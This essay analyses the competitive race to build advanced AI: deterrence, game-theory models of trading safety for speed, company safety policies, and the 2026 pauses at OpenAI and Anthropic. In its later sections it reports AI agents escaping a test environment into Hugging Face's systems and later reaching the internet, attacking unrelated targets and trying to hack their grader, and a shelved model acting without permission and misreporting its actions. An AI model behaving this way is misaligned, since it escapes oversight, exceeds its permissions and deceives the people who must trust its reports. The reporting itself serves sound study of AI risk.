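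Being first could matter a great deal even if deterrence holds. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI could also give its side a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time, if it found every enemy intrusion in that side's computers and shut down the enemy's command systems. But he thinks AI would probably favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

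Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, think the stakes of the AI competition depend on whether deterrence survives. If it doesn't, AI could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten the others. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare for either outcome by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. That would make coming second less dangerous and so reduce the pressure to race.

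### The American nuclear monopoly

The clearest lead any country has had in a decisive weapon was probably that of the United States, which was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It also had the world's largest economy, which the war had left undamaged.

The United States got surprisingly little control over the Soviet Union from its monopoly on atomic bombs. In 1946 the Soviets rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, with Soviet backing. That June, Stalin blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. President Truman supplied the city by air for almost a year and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though the ones he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs.

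One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, about nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, because it could produce the nuclear material only slowly. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops might meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Some Americans argued for attacking before the Soviets had a bomb, but Truman never adopted the idea.

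America's nuclear lead didn't last, either. Soviet scientists were capable, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them details of the American design, which they copied for their first bomb. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects something similar with AI. He thinks Chinese laboratories are close enough to build a superintelligence soon after America does, so he doubts that America could keep a monopoly unless being first gave it a decisive advantage immediately.

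AI might be different because it can help build its own successor. Having the atomic bomb first did little to speed up American work on the next weapon. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955, so the American lead shrank from about four years to three. If AI systems can do most of the research that produces better ones, a lead in AI could grow instead.

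## What formal models say about racing and catastrophe

Mathematical models of the race also depend on whether a lead in AI would last, because anyone who builds one has to put a value on finishing first. The models use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would slow the race, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

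### Trading safety for speed

Most later modellers cite Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

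Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on the enmity between teams. It is as good as a team's own success when there is no enmity and as bad as a disaster when there is full enmity.

A team can add at most one point to its score by giving up all safety. That rarely changes who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by being reckless.

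Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose enmity is full, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the next. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win with a level just under 0.2. The rival would take that almost 20% chance of success, because losing would be worth nothing to it. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.3. The rival could then win only by giving up safety completely, which would also be worth nothing. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

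When capabilities range from 0 to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. Cutting safety harms a team only if it wins, since a losing team never builds its AI. Two equal teams each win half the time, but five each win only a fifth of the time, so each is less likely to be harmed by its own safety cuts. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is at half its maximum, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. The risk falls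 because only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Knowing about rivals' progress can raise the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. If enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own, but it is safest if no team knows even its own. The leading AI companies are now nearer to knowing each other's capabilities, the bottom row of the table, since anyone can test their public models.

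### A prisoner's dilemma between countries

The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to get AGI first, but a country that accelerates alone has the better chance. If either accelerates, the model lowers both countries' payoffs when AGI arrives, to represent harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

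Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the country that gets it first and 2 to the other, and a country that accelerates alone wins 70% of the time. The table uses these invented numbers to show the average value a country can expect.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | If the shared cost is 1 | If the shared cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 6.6 | 5.6 |
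| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When the cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 by holding back. When the cost is 2, the game becomes a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. The game changes from one to the other at a cost of 1.6, which is the extra chance of winning from accelerating alone (0.2) times the difference in value between first and second place (8).

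If the rival accelerates, though, a country does better to accelerate too, however great the harm. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries suffer the full harm once either accelerates, even if the cautious one finishes first. A country that holds back alone therefore gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries face the same choice each round until AGI arrives, with smaller returns from ordinary AI along the way. In the example with a cost of 1, assume each country keeps the same pace throughout. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable when holding back together earns a country at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 0.6. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while both countries think AGI is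 far off.

### When the size of the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, models a later stage of the race, when two countries could deploy AGI and each must decide whether to go first. The winner takes the prize, but a disaster would hurt both countries equally.

Suppose AGI is worth 100, deploying it costs 10, the chance that it is safe is 80%, and a disaster would cost each country 1,000. A country that deploys expects 80 from AGI, minus 10 for deployment and 200 for the risk of disaster, or −130. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −200. A country that thinks its rival will deploy therefore deploys too, even though it expects a loss.

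If the loss from disaster were 10,000 instead, deploying would give −1,930 and waiting −2,000, so deploying would still be better by 70. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both choices, so it cancels out.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values in which countries deploy at an expected loss. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, deploying first beats coming second when AGI is worth more than 12.5, but it has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 262.5. If the loss is 10,000, the upper threshold rises to about 2,500 and the lower one stays the same, so a worse disaster makes the suicide region larger.

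A country that trusts itself more than its rival has even more reason to go first. If it thinks its own AGI is 80% safe and its rival's is 70% safe, it expects −300 from waiting, so it should deploy even if AGI is worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". But if it thought its rival's AGI was 90% safe, it should wait, because it would expect −100 from waiting and −130 from going first.

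The argument's main weakness is that it leaves out the case in which neither country deploys. Both would then get 0, which is better than any other payoff in the example. Tan says his model differs from RAND's because RAND describes countries deciding whether to start racing, while he describes a race already under way, in which each country expects the other to continue. His result therefore applies to a government that is sure its rival will deploy, and it doesn't rule out two governments holding back together. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where waiting usually means that everyone survives, so the prospect of a worse war is a stronger deterrent.

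Tan considers two ways to change the incentives. One is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With a share of about 49% in the example, neither country would deploy before deployment was good for the two of them together. The other is to charge the country that deploys for the harm. The charge would have to be twice the loss each country suffers in a disaster, and Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money for a global catastrophe. He thinks a smaller charge would still discourage countries from risking survivable disasters.

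### How bad a disaster must be for pausing to pay

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result in a model with a frontrunner and a laggard. A country that pauses makes its own system safe and may still win. A country that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Roussel and colleagues base that number on surveys of AI researchers and note that it is very uncertain.

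A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus *W*, the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, a safe loss is worth 0. If either country loses control, both receive −*C*. When *C* is 2, losing control is as bad as two safe wins are good.

Suppose the frontrunner has a 75% chance of winning when both countries pause, or odds of three to one. A country that races alone multiplies its odds by *e* raised to the power (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *s* is its safety and *σ* measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With *s* = 0.85 and *σ* = 0.5, the exponent is 0.3, so the odds rise by a factor of about 1.35. Racing alone therefore raises the frontrunner's chance from 75% to about 80%, and pausing alone lowers it to about 69%. The laggard's chance rises from 25% to about 31% if it races alone and falls to about 20% if it pauses alone.

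The frontrunner should pause whatever the laggard does. If *W* is 1 and both countries pause, the frontrunner's payoff is 0.75. If it races while the laggard pauses, its payoff is at most 0.68 (0.80 × 0.85), even if losing control does no harm beyond the lost prize. In general, pausing is best for the frontrunner if *C* is at least 0.43*W* − 1 when the laggard pauses, or 0.50*W* − 1 when the laggard races. Since *W* is never more than 1, both thresholds are negative, so any *C* of zero or more meets them.

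The laggard has more to gain from speed. If *W* is 1 and the frontrunner pauses, the laggard gets 0.25 by pausing and 0.31 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) by racing. The two payoffs are equal when *C* is about 0.30. For any *W*, if the frontrunner pauses, the laggard should pause when *C* is at least 1.30*W* − 1. If the frontrunner races, the threshold is 1.49*W* − 1. If *W* is below about 0.67, the laggard should pause whatever the frontrunner does, however small the disaster.

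So in this example a disaster less than a third as bad as winning is good would be enough to make both countries pause. But the result depends heavily on *σ*, because a small gain in speed has a much larger effect on who wins when uncertainty is low. If *σ* is 0.1 and the frontrunner still has a 75% chance when both pause, racing alone multiplies a country's odds by about 4.5. The table shows the smallest *C* at which pausing is best.

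| Uncertainty and winner's advantage | Frontrunner, if laggard pauses | Frontrunner, if laggard races | Laggard, if frontrunner pauses | Laggard, if frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 0.5, *W* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| *σ* = 0.5, *W* = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *σ* = 0.1, *W* = 1 | 0.29 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 13.8 |
| *σ* = 0.1, *W* = 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 6.4 |

When *σ* is 0.1 and *W* is 1, both countries race if *C* is below 2.9. Between 2.9 and 3.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the result depends on trust. Above 3.9, both pause. Roussel and colleagues also describe "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This happens in the table's top row if *C* is below 0.30.

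They present the model as support for a moratorium on superintelligence, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. But in the worked example, a frontrunner that pauses while its rival races still wins 69% of the time, which couldn't happen if it had really stopped developing superintelligence. "Pausing" here is closer to developing carefully, or stopping briefly, than to the ban they want. A country that followed a ban while its rival ignored it would be much worse off than one that paused in this sense.

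### Races in which players can respond

In most of these models, each player chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

If the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, the firms don't both race for ever, because a leader would gain by slowing down, at least for a while. In between, either pattern is possible. Faster safety research lowers the two cutoffs that separate these ranges, which makes restraint easier to sustain. In one of the paper's illustrations, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If it moved at nine-tenths of their top speed, the cutoffs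 would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both results can be right, since a team that chooses only once cuts corners when it knows a rival is close, while firms trying to hold back together need to see whether the other is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

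*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the rivalry between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, each country does best to sabotage the other. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model. Root finds that cooperation to stop AGI from spreading could become possible if the countries also take account of risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

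### Putting dates and probabilities on a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much three competing laboratories would gain by slowing down together. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, and a disaster at any of them wipes out the future profits of all three.

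In the main version, racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If the rule can delay them by no more than a year, the risk is 47%. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four or five.

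The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, though. Gan takes them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the reward for arriving early so that three laboratories would race at that speed. If the scenario is right, the model can show how the risk changes when laboratories slow down, but it is not evidence that the real risk is 75%.

Laboratories race because they want the prize and because each ignores the harm that its speed does to the others, and most of the danger comes from these two motives together. If arriving early no longer helped a laboratory win the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If laboratories still competed for the prize but each took into account all the danger it created, the risk would fall to 33%.

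If every laboratory had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, because the laboratories would also race faster. One laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a common rule. If all the laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. This result leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

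For countries, Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that a pause gets harder to keep as computing power grows. With more computing power, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months.

### Why the models disagree

One reason is the size of the prize. In the RAND example with a cost of 1, raising the value of second place from 2 to 6 would make mutual restraint stable. Roussel and colleagues get the same effect by lowering the winner's advantage, and Tan gets it by sharing the prize.

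Tan attributes his result to both countries sharing the loss, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both countries also suffer from a disaster in the model from Roussel and colleagues. Whether a country can lower the risk by holding back matters more. In the worked example from Roussel and colleagues, the chance of losing control is 15% if both countries race. If the frontrunner pauses alone, it still has a good chance of finishing first safely. The laggard has only a 31% chance of winning and then a 15% chance of losing control, so the overall risk falls to about 5%. In the RAND and Tan models, a country can't affect what its rival does, and holding back alone doesn't lower the risk at all.

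Countries would have a stronger reason to be careful if a disaster hurt only the country that deployed AGI. In Tan's example, waiting would then have a payoff of 0, and a country would deploy only if it expected to gain.

Leaders' beliefs about the risk make little difference in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because the model ties the speed a country gains to the safety it gives up. A government that put the risk of racing at 1% would also gain very little speed from it. But a leader who dismisses the danger, as Trump does, may expect racing to be both fast and safe. Suppose racing still raises the laggard's chance of winning from 25% to 31%, but the laggard thinks the risk of losing control is 1% instead of 15%. If *W* is 1 and the frontrunner pauses, the laggard should pause only if *C* is at least 18, compared with 0.30 before. The frontrunner should pause only if *C* is at least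 5.5.

Roussel and colleagues expect fear of losing control to keep growing. They cite polls, open letters from scientists and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. Public opinion may push governments toward restraint, but in their model leaders make the choice, and they may be less worried than the public.

### What the models leave out and what could be measured

None of these models includes both a race between countries and a race between companies within each country. In Gan's model the laboratories have no foreign rivals, and in RAND's the countries decide everything for their companies. Roussel and colleagues point out that a government that wants to hold back may also have an election to win. Most of the models give every player the same goal, although China may care more about wide use of AI than about AGI. Abraham and colleagues list this possible difference in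 goals among the things they left out.

Some inputs to the formal models can be measured. Researchers already estimate how far apart the contenders are, though less well for unreleased AI models. Laboratories know how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and auditors could check their figures. Laboratories could also record how long safety tests delay a release, which would give some idea of how much speed they gain by skimping on safety.

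*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental race in which players choose between safe steps of 1 and unsafe steps of 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average and the leader takes a prize, but unsafe steps raise the chance that the winner loses everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that human players take more risks when they are behind. This fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which laggards face greater temptation. However, only the winner can lose everything in that game, so it can't show how people act when a disaster would hurt everyone.

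The inputs that matter most are much harder to measure. Nobody has observed a superintelligence escape control or a country gain lasting dominance from AI, so the severity of the disaster, its probability and the winner's advantage are still matters of judgement.

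## How competition has changed safety practice at AI companies

In most formal models of the race, closely matched competitors give up some safety for speed. AI companies have now competed closely for several years, and their policies, launches and delays show how far they do this. Competition has led them to weaken some of their promises. Yet in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally slowed part of their work for weeks, which competition is supposed to make very hard.

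### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies publish policies on how they will handle models that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI drew criticism for a sentence it added to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The sentence has no effect until OpenAI uses it, but it allows the least careful developer to influence OpenAI's standards.

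Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

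In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress, but in fewer circumstances. If it has a clear lead, it will delay for as long as it thinks the lead is significant. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained the risks and Anthropic can't yet do the same. If just one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic will try hard to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

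These promises don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The first will also seldom apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was about to build a comparable model, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's latest flagship within days. These terms date from February, and Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

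Competition was one of several reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they could help anyone make a weapon. Slower laboratory studies might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Some protections, such as security against the best state hackers, were also beyond any one company. An Anthropic executive cited competition, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

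Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of rivalry weakening a safety promise. It is not evidence that Anthropic released any particular model with weaker protections, and it added a requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months. The clearest damage was to trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless.

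### Testing time and research staff

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models, compared with months in the past. People familiar with the testing attributed the change to pressure to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could explain some of the difference, but automated tests may miss dangers that take people a long time to find. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

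Competition has also changed what researchers work on. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources from experimental research to improving ChatGPT as Google and Anthropic caught up, and that senior staff left as a result. In December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" over Google's progress. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to an executive, the code red didn't directly determine when GPT-5.2 came out, but the extra staff and attention helped the launch. These reports concern long-term research in general, so they are only weak evidence that OpenAI did less safety work.

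### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

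Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count in which signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was notably absent.

The signers experience the competitive pressure firsthand, and senior people at rival companies rarely agree in public. Still, they described an incentive and didn't cite any test that a company had cut short. Their claim that a company can't slow down alone also gives their employers an excuse for not trying. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would close immediately.

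### What the pauses stopped

OpenAI slowed down alone that summer. In July, two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be able to discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again in September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Anthropic's delay followed in November, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The table shows how much each decision covered. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Pre-training is the earlier and most expensive stage, in which a model gains its basic abilities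 from a huge amount of data.

| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and the largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller training runs under stricter controls, and preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models | Sales of existing models |
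| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic's delay | Pre-training of its next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

OpenAI says its summer measures caused great cost and delay. It gives a figure for only one continuing expense, monitoring, which it says adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they didn't say how large it was.

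Not all of OpenAI's rivals joined its summer pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and in late November it was roughly level with Anthropic, even though it had paused again and shelved a release. OpenAI evidently stayed near the front despite pausing for a few weeks, though it might not have if it had paused for six months.

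It is less clear how much safer the summer pause made OpenAI's models. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. But Mint reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model meant to be offline reached the internet, and OpenAI then began its second pause.

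Accounts of that second pause differ. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes a halt to training on tasks that involve external tools, which is narrower than the pause Mint describes. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model sometimes acted without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Customers wouldn't want an agent like that, so shelving it may have been good for business as well as safety.

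Amodei said no safety incident had caused Anthropic's delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. At the recent pace, Epoch's index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, less than a third of the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous record.

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, so it could afford to wait. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security work wasn't far enough along by January. Extending it while OpenAI kept releasing better models would be much more expensive.

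### Whether a careful company should compete

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers, more than 1,000 within a week, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor.

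The record supports both accusations. Anthropic dropped the promise, and in June it published research showing that Claude was writing most of the new code in its own codebase, according to Nolan. Amodei can ask for a law that slows every company and compete until there is one without contradicting himself, but in the meantime Anthropic is helping to build the technology it warns about.

The accusations don't show that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. In August, OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic said it didn't need to, but OpenAI's models had just broken into another company. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next flagship model without an incident forcing it to.

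In its defence, Anthropic argues that a careful developer at the frontier improves the whole field. It calls this a "race to the top", in which its example encourages rivals to strengthen their safeguards. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to its own within months of its first, and that California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

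It is hard to know how much credit Anthropic deserves for OpenAI's and Google's safety policies. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the two companies might have written theirs anyway. The best evidence for Anthropic's argument may be OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, and the company cited that threshold when it explained the pause, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had given up its own promise to pause several months earlier, but if OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic, Anthropic's example helped to slow a rival down.

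But a careful company can also set a bad example. Critics of the February change asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. Anthropic's presence also makes the race closer. In Gan's model, a third racing laboratory makes a catastrophe considerably more likely, so it would have to make the others much safer to offset the risk it adds. So far there is good evidence that Anthropic's example helped to spread written policies, but much less that it made its rivals more cautious in practice.

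### Separating the causes

OpenAI's summer pause had several possible causes. The Hugging Face incident became public in July, and the employees' statement was published on 28 July. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Shortly afterwards Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, TechSpot reported. OpenAI announced its measures on 18 August. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 1 September it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure.

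Companies were already under legal and government pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fitted new laws in California and the European Union. That summer the Trump administration temporarily suspended two Anthropic models and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, so some delays were not the companies' choice. Companies also have to consider the legal liability that Sacks warned them about.

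Staff can also press companies not to race. In September OpenAI's Pachocki called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd", and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his departure, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. Competition for a small number of researchers may lead companies to take more care in order to keep them.

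Some apparent effects of rivalry may instead come from competition law. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly help.

Companies already have much of the data that would help separate these causes. For each model, they could record the planned release date, the days and computing power spent on safety tests, the problems found and the reason for any change of plan. Researchers could compare these records with rivals' launch dates. Suppose a company usually tests a model for 40 days, but for only 25 when a rival has released a better one in the previous month. If the models were about equally risky and the law hadn't changed, competition would be the most likely explanation.

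Minutes of internal meetings would show whether a decision to pause came before or after an incident or a political threat. New laws that cover only some developers would also help identify causes. If testing became longer only at the companies a law covered, while all developers faced the same rivals, the law would probably be the cause.

Independent auditors would have to collect the data, because the public now sees a biased sample. Companies announce their pauses, while reports of rushed tests mostly come from leaks. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they have quietly delayed a model, or shortened a test without anyone complaining.

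## Whether the contenders can agree to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work for a few weeks in 2026. A longer slowdown would probably require an agreement, because a company or country that slows down alone can't be sure that its rivals will too. Congress could impose a slowdown on the American companies, but the United States and China would have to negotiate one and then each check that the other was complying.

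### The September proposal

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), the essay that began the dispute, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

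Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter in which Musk and others asked for a six-month pause. He still thinks a pause then would have been pointless, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous AI from models too weak to deceive anyone. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

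Amodei proposed that each company let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting such evaluators in.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Musk's support was narrower, since he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against criminals who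 want to misuse a model, but not against AI that builds better AI inside a laboratory, which was Amodei's first reason for writing.

Trump refused the next day. Altman answered, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

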